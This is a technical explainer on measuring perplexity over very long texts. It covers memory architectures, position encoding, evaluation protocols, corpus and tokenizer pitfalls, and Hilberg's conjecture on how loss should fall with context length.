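# Perplexity on very long texts as a test of whether a language model can handle unbounded input

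## What perplexity is and how language models hold a long text

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Perplexity measures how well those probabilities predict a given text, and a lower number means better prediction. Researchers can compute it over a text of any length, and they often use results on very long texts as evidence that a model can take unlimited input. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) reported steady perplexity over four million tokens from models trained on sequences of a few thousand, and said its method lets such models work on "text of infinite length". *LM-Infinite*, which presents another method, reported reaching 200 million tokens "while retaining perplexity".

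A steady perplexity curve over four million tokens shows that the model kept functioning, but it doesn't show whether the model used anything from the first book to predict token 3,999,999. Saying that the model "has read four million tokens" suggests that it did.

### From probabilities to perplexity

Before a model can process a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. At each position the model then gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities sum to one. To score the model, an evaluator looks up the probability p that it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss on that token is −ln p, in units called nats. A token that the model held certain costs nothing, a coin-flip costs 0.69 nats, and a one-in-a-thousand surprise costs 6.9. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss:

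perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ] )

Suppose the text so far is "The ship entered" and the next four tokens are "the harbour at dawn".

| Token that came next | Probability the model gave it | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| harbour | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| at | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| dawn | 0.10 | 2.303 |

The losses add up to 4.605, their mean is 1.151, and exp(1.151) is 3.16. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. Multiplying the probabilities gives the same answer, since the whole phrase has probability 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the fourth root of 1/0.01 is 3.16. Taking the root gives a per-token figure. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *Large Language Models* explains that evaluators need such a figure to compare texts of different lengths, because a text's probability shrinks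 with every added token.

Now suppose an early chapter explained that the captain only ever comes in at dawn, and a better model uses this to give "dawn" a probability of 0.8. Perplexity on the phrase falls from 3.16 to 1.88. In a text of 10,000 tokens with a perplexity of 10, the same improvement on one token lowers the perplexity of the whole text only to 9.998. Averaging over a long text can therefore hide whether a model remembered an important detail.

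According to the same textbook chapter, perplexities of different models should be compared with caution, because perplexity is measured per token and different tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens. In *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size*, Kannekanti, Chavan and Sandilya (2026) counted 30.5 tokens for an average English news sentence with the tokenizer of LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, and 26.6 with that of Qwen2.5-7B, from Alibaba. If both models gave such a sentence the same overall probability, with a total loss of 60 nats, LLaMA's perplexity would be about 7.1 and Qwen's about 9.5. This problem doesn't affect the shape of a single model's perplexity curve along a text, which is one reason to examine the shape of a curve before its level.

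### Four kinds of memory

To predict "dawn" from something in chapter one, a model must still have some trace of chapter one when it reaches that word. The survey *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) treats memory designs as different answers to the same few questions, including what the model stores, how it updates the store and how long it keeps things.

**Full attention.** Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that pass information between tokens through a mechanism called attention. For each token, an attention layer computes a key, a value and a query. The key works like a label and the value like the contents filed under it. When a new token arrives, the layer compares its query with the key of every earlier token, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. Old keys and values never change, so the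 software stores them in a key-value cache.

Nothing gets thrown away here, and Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, accordingly describe full attention as designed for "nearly lossless recall". The price is a cache that grows with every token. Its size in bytes is

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. For LLaMA 7B that is 2 × 32 × 32 × 128 × 2, or 512 KiB for each token. Later models let several query heads share one key-value head, and Kannekanti and colleagues give 128 KiB per token for Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral, and 56 KiB for Qwen2.5-7B. Sharing shrinks the constant and leaves the growth alone. On a 16 GB graphics card LLaMA ran out of memory at 32,000 tokens; four million would need about 2.1 terabytes. For the much larger Llama-3-70B,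 *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) puts a single million-token sequence at 328 GB, more than four high-end accelerators can hold. Time grows too, since every new token has to consult all the old ones.

**Sliding-window attention** saves memory by letting each token attend to only the most recent W tokens and deleting the rest. The first version of Mistral 7B has a window of 4,096 tokens, and its cache stops growing at 512 MiB however long the text gets. A token is fully available until it leaves the window, and then the layer has no access to it. *Anchor* (2026) notes that once memory use stops growing with the text, the span from which the model can retrieve stops growing too.

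Information from outside the window could in principle still reach a token indirectly. Tokens near the edge of the window have already attended to tokens further back, so information could move forward by up to one window per layer. Mistral's developers calculated a theoretical reach of about 131,000 tokens for their model's 32 layers.

Kannekanti and colleagues checked this with a retrieval test, which plants a fact in a long text and then asks the model for it. In their version, usually called passkey retrieval, the fact is a five-digit number, the surrounding text is repetitive filler, and the prompt ends by asking for the number. Other versions call the fact a "needle". Mistral found the number in all 72 trials where it lay within 4,089 tokens of the end, and in none of the 62 where it lay 4,098 or more tokens from the end. The relays may carry other information, but they did not carry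 the five digits. Kannekanti and colleagues note that the test is narrow, since it shows whether a model can recover an exact string, not how well it uses a long document.

Because of this weakness, few designers now rely on windows alone. According to *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (2026), a model with only a window forgets which problem it is solving once its reasoning outgrows the window, so models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss alternate windowed layers with full-attention layers. The cache of the full-attention layers still keeps growing as the text gets longer.

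**A recurrent state.** A recurrent model keeps no list of past tokens. It keeps a block of numbers of fixed size and revises it at each step. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, write the general form as

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

where xₜ is the new input, hₜ the state, Aₜ determines how much of the old state survives and Bₜ how the new input enters. The output depends on the past only through hₜ. If something is not in the state, the model has no other route to it.

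The update rule determines what the state loses and when. A common one in 2026 is the gated delta rule, which *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (Shin, 2026) describes for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models. At each token, the rule multiplies the whole state by a decay factor between 0 and 1. It also uses the state as a lookup table, correcting what the table returns for the new token's key towards the new value. This overwrites whatever was stored under a similar key. With a constant decay factor of 0.999, an entry would lose half its strength every 693 tokens, and nothing measurable would be left after 100,000. The real factor varies with the input, so a model can learn to keep some things much longer, but it still has to fit everything into the same space. In Qwen3.5-4B, the recurrent layers hold about 12.6 million numbers however long the text is.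 The attention layers, a quarter of the total, have a cache that grows with the text and reaches that size after 768 tokens.

Such mixtures are now common among open-weight models. They greatly reduce the memory needed for long texts, though it still grows with length. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 69 layers with a fixed-size state and 24 with a growing cache. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) estimates, partly from assumed dimensions, that the model needs about 24 GiB at a million tokens, compared with about 2.5 TiB for a fully dense stack of the same depth.

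**Weights updated while reading.** A model's weights are the numbers that training fixes, and normally they stay fixed afterwards. Tandon and colleagues let part of them go on changing. As the model reads, it predicts each token, measures its loss, and adjusts the weights W by a small step in the direction that would have lowered that loss:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η∇ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

Here ℓₜ is the loss on token t, ∇ℓₜ is the direction in which it rises fastest, and η is the step size. In the actual system, the model takes about one step per thousand tokens, changes only some of the weights in the last quarter of its layers, and uses a sliding window of about 8,000 tokens for recent text. Neither the memory nor the time per token grows with the length of the text, and at 128,000 tokens the model runs 2.7 times faster than one with full attention. Text that has left the window affects predictions only through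 the changes it made to the weights. Those changes may preserve a good deal about an author's style or a book's subject, but they are unlikely to preserve a telephone number from page three, because nothing in any single step specifically favors keeping it.

### Why distant positions are new to a model

A model can fail on a long text even when it has enough memory. Attention as described so far ignores token order, because a query and a key give the same score wherever their tokens are in the text. Transformers therefore need to encode position, usually with rotary position encoding, which *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced.

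The encoding splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow on a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair turns at its own speed, like the hands of a clock. When the layer compares a query at position t with a key at position s, their positions affect the score only through the difference t − s. The model therefore learns about distances, such as "three tokens back", rather than absolute positions.

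*How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie, 2026) compares the different rotation speeds to lenses. A fast pair separates neighbouring tokens sharply, but it soon completes a full turn, after which a distance of 8 looks much like a distance of 2. A slow pair covers a wide range of distances but makes nearby tokens harder to tell apart.

Problems with long texts start in the slow pairs. In a common configuration (128 numbers per head, a base constant of 10,000), the fastest pair completes a turn in about six tokens, and the slowest takes about 54,000. If training sequences stop at 4,096 tokens, the slowest pair never turns more than 27 degrees between any two tokens. At a distance of 32,768 tokens, it turns 217 degrees, and training did not determine how the model should handle that angle. Huo and Li (2026), in *Periodic and Harmonic Periodic RoPE for Length Extrapolation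 in LLMs*, call this position exhaustion. A standard remedy, position interpolation, slows the rotation of every pair so that the longer text fits within the range of angles used in training, with some loss of resolution.

Kannekanti and colleagues produced what looks like this failure by switching off Mistral's window without changing its weights. At 8,000 tokens, about the context length its developers list, the model found the number in all 59 trials, including those at distances where the windowed version had failed. At 16,000 and 32,000 tokens it failed all 30 trials and produced junk, even when the number was only about 1,650 tokens from the end. With the window back on, it found every nearby number at those lengths but none of the distant ones. The window kept the model working at 32,000 tokens but cut it off from most of the text. This pattern fits the positional explanation, because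 a window keeps each layer from having to handle unfamiliar distances, but the experiment did not isolate that cause.

Recurrent models of the kind Buitrago Ruiz and Gu describe don't use rotation angles, but after enough updates they can still reach states unlike any that arose in training.

### Three meanings of "handles unbounded input"

People who say that a model handles input of any length may mean that it can keep processing tokens indefinitely without exhausting the machine's resources. Whether it can depends on how its memory and compute needs grow with the input. Models with a fixed window, a recurrent state or a fixed set of updatable weights can do this, but models with full attention cannot.

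People who say a model can handle unbounded input may mean that its predictions do not get worse as the text gets longer, which researchers call length generalisation. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu define this strictly, using the perplexity at each position averaged over many texts. They find the position within the training length where perplexity is lowest, and the model generalises to length T if perplexity never rises above that value from that position to T.

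Or they may mean that the model uses text from arbitrarily far back, so that a detail from the first chapter can still change a prediction in the last. Someone who gives a model a long contract or a year of correspondence presumably wants this, and it is by far the most demanding of the three meanings.

A loss curve directly measures only whether predictions get worse. It shows nothing about memory use except that the run could be completed. A flat curve is almost no evidence that a model uses distant text, because a model can produce one while ignoring everything outside a recent window. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu note that a model would do reasonably well on a sequence of any length if it based each prediction only on a recent stretch of text as long as its training sequences. Xiao and colleagues' four-million-token method keeps the first few tokens and a recent window and discards everything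 between, and they acknowledged this limit in their conference talk with a slide that reads "Non-stop chatting ≠ Infinite context".

A falling curve is more interesting because it means later tokens are easier to predict. The distant text may be helping the model, or the later parts of books may be easier to predict anyway. To tell which, an experimenter has to score the same token with and without the distant text.

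## How loss is measured along a long text

To score a model on a book, an evaluator has to decide how much of the preceding text to give the model for each prediction. That choice can change the score by more than the difference between two models, and it also changes what the score measures.

### Separate chunks and overlapping windows

The cheapest protocol cuts the text into chunks of L tokens, often the training length, and scores each chunk as if it were a complete text. If tokens are numbered from zero, the chunk that holds token i starts at s(i) = L × ⌊i/L⌋, and the score for N tokens is

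mean loss = −(1/N) × Σᵢ ln p(xᵢ | tokens s(i) to i − 1)

*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), which documents the evaluation toolkit lm-eval, gives the example of a 4,500-token document and a model with a 2,048-token context. The toolkit splits the document into three chunks, the last only 404 tokens long, and adds up their losses.

Nothing carries over from one chunk to the next. A chunk may begin in the middle of a sentence, and the model has to predict its first tokens with almost no context. Press, Smith and Lewis (2020), in *Shortformer*, call this the "early token curse". In chunks of 128 tokens, about half of the tokens have fewer than 64 tokens before them, but in chunks of 1,024 only about 6% do. If the missing context adds one nat to the loss on each of the first 100 tokens of a chunk, then with chunks of 1,000 tokens the mean loss rises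 by 0.1 nats and perplexity by about 10.5%. With chunks of 2,000, the mean loss rises by half as much. So the score improves as the chunks get longer, even if the model never uses tokens more than 100 back.

Overlapping windows reduce the penalty from scoring tokens with little context. The evaluator moves a window of L tokens forward by a stride of S tokens at a time and scores only the S newest tokens in it. After the first window, every scored token has between L − S + 1 and L tokens of context. With L = 2,048 and S = 512, the minimum is 1,537, and the run takes about four times as much computation as separate chunks. A stride of one gives every token the full window but is extremely slow. One of Press and colleagues' models processed 14,700 tokens per second in separate chunks and 5 per second with a stride of one.

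Press and colleagues trained a series of transformers on Wikipedia articles with different input lengths and scored each model both ways.

| Input length in tokens | Perplexity, separate chunks | Perplexity, windows with stride 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 23.81 | 19.76 |
| 512 | 20.10 | 18.41 |
| 1,024 | 19.11 | 17.97 |
| 3,072 | 18.65 | 17.92 |

Going from 1,024 to 3,072 tokens appears to lower perplexity by 0.46 points with chunks, but by only 0.05 with windows. Most of the apparent reduction with chunks came from having fewer chunk starts.

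The same confusion can make a model appear to benefit from text beyond its training length. *Train Short, Test Long* (2021) introduced ALiBi, a way of encoding position that lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. The perplexity of one ALiBi model, trained on 512-token sequences, improved from 19.73 to 18.40 when the evaluation chunks grew from 512 to 3,072 tokens. With a stride of one, its perplexity worsened slightly over the same range, from 17.98 to 18.30. The paper attributes the first result to the early token curse and acknowledges that the model might not be using anything beyond its training length.

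Scoring a text in separate chunks of L tokens only measures how well a model predicts text that arrives in pieces of that size. Sliding an L-token window along the text with a small stride, at several values of L, shows whether a longer stretch of recent text helps. With both methods, the model processes at most L tokens at once, so keeping L at the training length doesn't test how it handles longer input.

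### One pass, or a fixed passage with more text before it

To find out what happens as a text goes on, the evaluator feeds it to the model from first token to last and records the loss at every position. Averaging over many texts gives the position-wise loss

ℓ(t) = −(1/Nₜ) × Σ ln p(xₜ | all earlier tokens of the same text)

where Nₜ is the number of texts that reach position t. Its exponential is the position-wise perplexity on which Buitrago Ruiz and Gu based their definition of length generalisation. This is the most direct test of whether a model keeps working. It is weaker evidence about the use of distant text, since later tokens may be easier or harder in themselves.

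Position-wise curves are also noisy. Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization*, used 256 sequences of 131,072 tokens and added 4,096 sequences of 8,192 tokens to reduce noise in the early part of the curve. Beyond position 8,192, each point averages only 256 tokens. If the losses on single tokens have a standard deviation of 3 nats, the standard error at each of these points is 0.19 nats, or about 20% in perplexity. Evaluators therefore often smooth over neighbouring positions. In *Screening Is Enough* (2026), each point is an average over the preceding 10% of the context. Smoothing reduces noise less than averaging the same number of independent tokens would, because hard-to-predict tokens cluster together.

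A fixed target gets around the problem of comparing different tokens. The evaluator picks a passage of m tokens that starts just after position a, and scores it again and again with more of the preceding text each time:

F(L) = −(1/m) × Σⱼ ln p(xₐ₊ⱼ | the L tokens up to position a, then the passage so far)

The passage stays the same, so its difficulty cancels out, and if F(L) falls, the added text must have helped. The Giraffe study of context extension used this kind of design. *Jet-Long* (2026) scores the next 1,024 tokens given the preceding L, for seven values of L from 4,000 to 128,000. This description could mean that the window grows backwards from a fixed passage or forwards from the start of the book. If it grows forwards, each L has a different target, and the result is a one-pass curve sampled at seven points.

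*Black-box language model explanation by context length probing* (2022) describes how to treat every token in a document as a target. A window moves forward one token at a time, and the evaluator keeps all the predictions made inside it, including those near its start. Each token then has one loss for every context length up to the window size. Starting a window only at every k-th token cuts the computation by a factor of k, but each token's losses are then at context lengths k tokens apart.

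Even a fixed target can mislead beyond the training length. Added text may help the model by supplying relevant information and also harm it by introducing unfamiliar positions or states. F(L) measures only the net effect, so a flat F(L) may mean that neither effect is present or that the two cancel.

### Curves and averages

Many papers plot the cumulative mean loss instead of the position-wise loss:

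C(T) = (1/T) × [ℓ(1) + ℓ(2) + … + ℓ(T)]

It gives a smooth line, but it reacts slowly. Suppose a model's loss is 2.5 nats for the first 32,000 tokens and 3.0 nats for the next 4,000. The cumulative mean is then

(32,000 × 2.5 + 4,000 × 3.0) / 36,000 = 2.556 nats

which is a perplexity of about 12.9. The perplexity at the end of the text is exp(3.0), or about 20.1. Both figures stood at 12.2 before the trouble began, so the cumulative curve has risen by 6% and the position-wise curve by 65%. The model would have to read another 28,000 tokens at the worse level before the cumulative mean had moved even halfway to 3.0. Cumulative curves are slow in the other direction too. They go on falling after the model has stopped improving, because the expensive opening tokens make up a shrinking share of the average.

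Other papers report a single average for each context length, as *MTraining* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does for perplexity on books. Depending on the protocol, this number may be a cumulative mean, an average over windows or the loss on a final passage. *Jet-Long* condenses its results further, into a geometric mean over the context lengths. If a model had a perplexity of 7.4 at five lengths and 24.5 at the sixth, the geometric mean would be 9.0, and a reader could easily miss the failure at the sixth.

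The result also depends on whether averaging comes before or after the exponential. For two equally long books with mean losses of 2 and 3 nats, pooling the losses and then taking the exponential gives a perplexity of 12.2, while averaging the two books' perplexities gives 13.7.

### A test of input length and protocol

*Rethinking Perplexity* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) compared two protocols on C4, a large collection of web pages. One scored inputs of 1,024 to 8,192 tokens in a single pass, and the other split the same inputs into windows of 1,024 tokens. The table gives the results for Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta. The last column is calculated from the one-pass scores. For example, the average over the last 1,024 tokens of a 2,048-token input can be calculated from the average over all 2,048 and the average over the first 1,024. This assumes that inputs of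 every length came from the same text, which is likely because the windowed score is identical to four decimal places in every row.

| Input length | One pass | 1,024-token windows | Implied perplexity on the newest half of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 15.73 | 15.71 | – |
| 2,048 | 14.65 | 15.71 | 13.6 |
| 4,096 | 13.89 | 15.71 | 13.2 |
| 8,192 | 12.93 | 15.71 | 12.0 |

The two protocols measure different quantities, the average loss with at most 1,024 tokens of context and the average loss with at most 8,192. Cheng and colleagues call the gap between them a bias and conclude that windowed scoring "systematically underestimates long-context performance", but a bias is a systematic error in estimating a single quantity. For someone who will run the model with a 1,024-token window, 15.71 is the right figure and 12.93 would be misleading.

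Llama-3.2-3B's perplexity of 15.71 was measured in windows, so it would be a mistake to quote it as a measure of how the model copes with 8,192 tokens. Comparing models across protocols would be a worse mistake. Qwen2.5-3B has lower perplexity than Llama under both protocols, at 13.05 to 15.71 in windows and 10.31 to 12.93 in one pass at 8,192 tokens. But comparing Qwen's windowed score of 13.05 with Llama's one-pass score of 12.93 would make Llama appear better.

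Part of the gap is probably due to the early token curse again. Cheng and colleagues describe their windows as sliding, but their formula averages the loss over all the tokens in each window, including the first few. The scores fit that formula. At 1,024 tokens the two protocols agree almost exactly, whereas scoring only the newest tokens in each window would have given clearly lower perplexity, as it did for Press and colleagues. But the early tokens can't explain the whole gap, because in the one-pass runs the implied perplexity still falls from 13.6 to 12.0 beyond position 1,024, where every token already has plenty of context.

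Whether that fall shows the model using distant text depends on how the inputs were put together, which the study does not specify. If they were cut at arbitrary points from one long stream, tokens at all positions were about equally hard to predict, and the extra context must have helped. If each input began at the top of a long web page, the later parts may just be more repetitive and so easier to predict. Oddly, Llama-3.2-3B also scores worse than the smaller Llama-3.2-1B at every length, so the direction of the curves seems more reliable than the exact values.

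### The usual texts and their traps

The standard corpus for long-text perplexity is PG-19, introduced in *Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling* (Rae, Potapenko and colleagues, 2019). It contains 28,752 Project Gutenberg books published before 1919, averaging 69,000 words each. The test set has 100 books and the validation set only 50, so a few unusual titles can change the average substantially. Rae and colleagues' model had a perplexity of 43.4 on the validation books and 33.6 on the test books. *General-purpose, long-context autoregressive modeling with Perceiver AR* (2022) reports a similar gap and attributes it to the small sets, noting that at least one validation book is arguably unlike anything in the training data.

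Another drawback of old books is that recent models have very probably trained on many of them, since they have been free to copy for decades. A model that has memorised a classic needs perhaps a page to recognise it, after which its loss is low at every position. The loss curve is flat and the perplexity excellent, even though the model could do just as well with a short window.

Newly published text is the obvious remedy. In *Uncheatable Eval*, Tan, Li and Shen (2026) collect new articles, fiction, papers and code for each round of testing, though they accept that recent text isn't necessarily clean. Their position curves stop at 32,768 bytes, only about 8,000 tokens of English. New texts of hundreds of thousands of tokens are much harder to find.

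Long documents are scarce. At roughly 1.3 tokens per word, the average PG-19 book ends at about token 90,000, so only the longer books contribute to the loss measured at position 128,000. *Screening Is Enough* notes that its test split had too few long documents for stable estimates at the longest contexts. The scarcity adds noise, and it can also change the shape of the curve, because the mix of texts changes with position. Suppose half the texts are novels with a loss of 2.5 nats throughout, the other half are reference works with a loss of 2.1, and only the reference works go past 100,000 tokens. Perplexity then drops from 10.0 to 8.2 at that point, even though the model predicts neither kind of text any better than before.

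Evaluators who run out of long documents join short ones. Kamber and Parhi did this because the median document in their corpus, the Pile, has only 438 tokens. A text of four million tokens would take about 45 average PG-19 books. The loss jumps at every join because the opening of a new document has little to do with the end of the last one. If the joins fall at different places in different sequences, averaging spreads the jumps over all positions and raises the whole curve slightly. More importantly, earlier documents are nearly useless for predicting the current one, so even a perfect model would produce a flat curve. Joined text can show that a model keeps working on long input, but it hardly tests whether the model uses text from far back.

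Loss curves have different slopes on other corpora. Proof-pile, a collection of mathematical writing often used in work on context extension, consists largely of research papers in LaTeX, the typesetting language of mathematics. A paper defines its notation early, repeats it for pages, and ends in proofs and a bibliography, so its late tokens are a different kind of text from its early ones. Source code repeats names and boilerplate even more. In Tan and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B-Base had a loss of 0.82 bits per byte on English fiction and 0.38 on Python. When a text passes from one kind of material to another, that change alone will move the loss curve.

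*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) uses 10,000 government reports, which are long and fairly uniform. It selects reports with at least 32,768 tokens under one reference tokenizer and cuts them off at that length, so the average loss at each position covers nearly the same documents.

Tokenizers add a difficulty that no choice of text removes. As the example of one news sentence in two tokenizations showed, equal total losses can appear as perplexities of 7.1 and 9.5. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens solves this:

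bits per byte = (number of tokens / number of bytes) × log₂(perplexity)

If that sentence is 130 bytes long, both models score 0.67 bits per byte. For PG-19, Rae and colleagues asked for the total loss to be divided by the number of words, which is also a fixed unit. Their test score of 33.6 is therefore a perplexity per word, equivalent to about 15 per token at 1.3 tokens per word. The difference matters when comparing it with a recent model's score on the same books.

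The horizontal axis of a loss curve needs the same care, because different tokenizers put token 32,000 at different places in the book. Tan and colleagues spread each token's loss evenly over its bytes and plot the loss by byte position. At each position, they average over the documents long enough to reach it.

Some papers report the average loss as perplexity. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives values on six PG-19 books such as 2.105 with 2,000 tokens of context and 2.015 with 64,000. Its formula averages the losses but never takes the exponential, so if the logarithms are natural, the actual perplexities are 8.21 and 7.50. The printed values therefore understate the improvement, showing a drop of 4% when perplexity fell by almost 9%.

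### Controls for a sound measurement

The most useful control is to score the same model on the same tokens with only the recent text in view. For a target token xᵢ and a recent stretch of K tokens, the context gain is

gᵢ = ln p(xᵢ | all earlier tokens) − ln p(xᵢ | the last K tokens)

A positive value means that text further back than K tokens made the right token more likely. Using a stride keeps the amount of computation manageable. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) uses K = 4,096 and a stride of 1,024 on government reports, which gives every target in the short condition between 4,096 and 5,119 tokens of context. In the short condition, a recurrent model starts again from an empty state at the beginning of the recent stretch.

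Comparing the one-pass curve with the short run helps explain a rise in loss. If the loss rises equally in both conditions, the text itself has become harder. If it rises only with the full text, the added length is causing the rise. If both stay flat and equal, the model keeps working but gains nothing, on average, from the text beyond K. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu proposed a related measure, Effective Remembrance, which is the distance between the model's two sets of predicted probabilities. It detects any influence of distant text but, unlike the context gain, doesn't show whether that influence helps or harms.

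K should be no longer than the training length, or the short run may have the same problem it is meant to detect. It should also be long enough that the early token curse has little effect. Testing two or three values of K shows roughly how far back the useful text lies.

An evaluation should use whole, recent documents long enough to reach the last position, and average over the same documents at every position. It should estimate uncertainty by resampling documents rather than tokens, because ten thousand tokens from one novel amount to far fewer than ten thousand independent observations. The full distribution of context gains is also worth publishing alongside the mean, which can hide a small number of tokens that depend strongly on distant text.

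## What theory predicts for loss at distant positions

To judge a measured curve, it helps to know what curve a perfect model would produce. Information theory gives part of the answer, on two idealising assumptions. The source of the text is stationary, which means that the statistics of a stretch of text don't depend on where it starts. And the predictor is ideal: it gives every token its true probability in light of everything before it. Its expected loss at a position is then the conditional entropy H, the uncertainty about the next token that remains for someone who knows the preceding text. Two lines show that this loss never rises with position:

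H(xₙ₊₁ | x₁ … xₙ) ≤ H(xₙ₊₁ | x₂ … xₙ), since extra context cannot raise uncertainty on average

H(xₙ₊₁ | x₂ … xₙ) = H(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁), since the source is stationary

More context cannot increase an ideal predictor's average loss over many texts, though it can increase the loss on a particular text. For example, if 300 pages of a detective novel implicate the wrong man, a reader who skipped them may be less surprised by the culprit's name.

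A real model's expected loss is this entropy plus a gap that measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. If the curve rises, either the entropy has risen because the text has changed, or the gap has grown faster than the entropy has fallen. The second case is a fault in the model, which would have had a lower loss if it had ignored the oldest text.

Real books are not stationary. They open with title pages and tables of contents, introduce most of their characters early, and may end in an index. An anthology changes author every few pages. Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, tested how much this matters by measuring loss on passages a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through 500 old books and 500 scientific documents. With equal amounts of context, the average loss was nearly the same at all three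 depths. Passages at the end of the scientific documents were slightly harder to predict when the context was short, possibly because of reference lists and appendices. The middle of a book is therefore close to stationary when averaged over hundreds of books, though any single book can still drift.

### Hilberg's conjecture

The argument so far allows the loss curve to fall steeply or barely at all. The usual guess about its shape goes back to Claude Shannon, who in 1951 had people predict the next letter of English texts and found that they improved with more context, up to about 100 letters. Wolfgang Hilberg reinterpreted Shannon's data in 1990. According to Dębowski's *Excess entropy in natural language* (2011), Hilberg saw about a dozen points on a "straightish line" and conjectured that the entropy of n characters grows roughly as √n.

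Taken literally, this would make text almost perfectly predictable in the long run. The version that researchers now test adds a linear term:

H(n) = hn + A × n^β, with β between 0 and 1

Here H(n) is the entropy of a block of n tokens, h is the loss per token that no amount of context can remove, and A sets the scale of the rest. The information that two adjacent blocks of length ℓ share is the entropy of each on its own minus the entropy of both together. The linear terms cancel:

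I(ℓ) = 2H(ℓ) − H(2ℓ) = A(2 − 2^β) × ℓ^β

The ideal predictor's loss at position n is the amount by which one more token raises H(n). Its excess over h is therefore approximately

βA × n^(β−1)

With β = 0.5, the excess loss halves each time the text quadruples in length. An excess of 0.2 nats at position 1,000 falls to 0.1 at 4,000 and 0.0125 at 256,000. The table compares this with a larger exponent and with a source that a finite number of parameters can describe. According to *Hilberg Exponents* (2014), the information shared by adjacent blocks from such a source grows only as the logarithm of their length, so the excess loss shrinks as 1/n.

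| Position | Excess loss in nats, β = 0.5 | β = 0.65 | Finite number of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 4,000 | 0.100 | 0.123 | 0.050 |
| 64,000 | 0.025 | 0.047 | 0.003 |
| 256,000 | 0.0125 | 0.029 | 0.0008 |
| 4,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.011 | 0.00005 |

Even a model with perfect memory would thus produce a nearly flat curve. With β = 0.5, perplexity falls by about 1.2% between positions 64,000 and 256,000. If per-token losses have a standard deviation of 3 nats, an evaluator would need about 460,000 independent tokens at each position for the difference to reach two standard errors. Measuring the context gain takes far fewer tokens, because most of the variation cancels.

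A tiny gain per token can add up to a lot of information. In the same example, the first 128,000 tokens share about 2,650 nats with the next 128,000, or only 0.02 nats per token predicted.

### Estimates of the exponent

Measuring β directly requires the true probabilities of long blocks of text, which can't be found by counting because most long phrases occur only once. In *L2M*, Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025) used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as a stand-in for the true distribution. They cut samples from PG-19 and Wikipedia in half and compared the model's total loss on the second half with and without the first. The drop in loss when the first half is included estimates the information the two halves share. Because the second half often begins mid-sentence, which artificially raises its loss when it stands alone, they corrected the estimate for its first two tokens using counts of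 token pairs. They also tried replacing the first half with one from another sample instead of leaving it out.

Both methods gave power laws over thousands of tokens. Lufkin and colleagues put the reported exponents at roughly 0.57 to 0.76, depending on the model, corpus and estimator. When Chen and colleagues cut the samples unequally, some fits gave exponents as high as 0.83.

Earlier estimates varied more. Hilberg's 0.5 came from sequences of at most 100 characters. Compression programs later gave about 0.95, which Chen and colleagues consider too high because the programs miss much of the structure in text. Another method gave 0.82, but it estimated that the shared information fell when one of the blocks got longer, which is mathematically impossible.

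Using a language model to estimate how much distant text could help prediction is circular, because the estimate depends on how much that text helped the model. If the model made no use of distant text, the language would appear to have no long-range structure. Chen and colleagues think their exponents are probably too low for this reason. Estimates of shared information at long lengths were indeed lower with DeepSeek V3 and the smaller Llama 3.1 70B than with Llama 3.1 405B.

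Lufkin and colleagues have made the most extensive measurements so far. They scored fixed 32-token passages with increasing amounts of preceding text. For four models, two from Meta and two from Alibaba, β was between 0.60 and 0.66 on books and between 0.56 and 0.63 on scientific documents. The loss was still falling at about 100 KiB of context, or roughly 25,000 tokens.

If Hilberg's formula holds, the benefit from doubling the context should shrink as a power of its length, with exponent 1 − β. For books, direct fits of this exponent gave 0.27 to 0.36, while the values calculated from β were 0.34 to 0.40. The agreement is decent, although the direct fits were lower every time. Computer code and machine-checkable proofs did not follow a power law. For code, each doubling helped about equally up to around 1 KiB, so the table above can't be used to predict loss curves on software repositories.

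Results from short contexts suggest similar values of β. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, trained models from scratch and fitted the early part of their loss curves. The excess loss shrank with exponents of 0.325 on simple machine-written stories and 0.265 on Wikipedia articles, which correspond to β of about 0.68 and 0.74.

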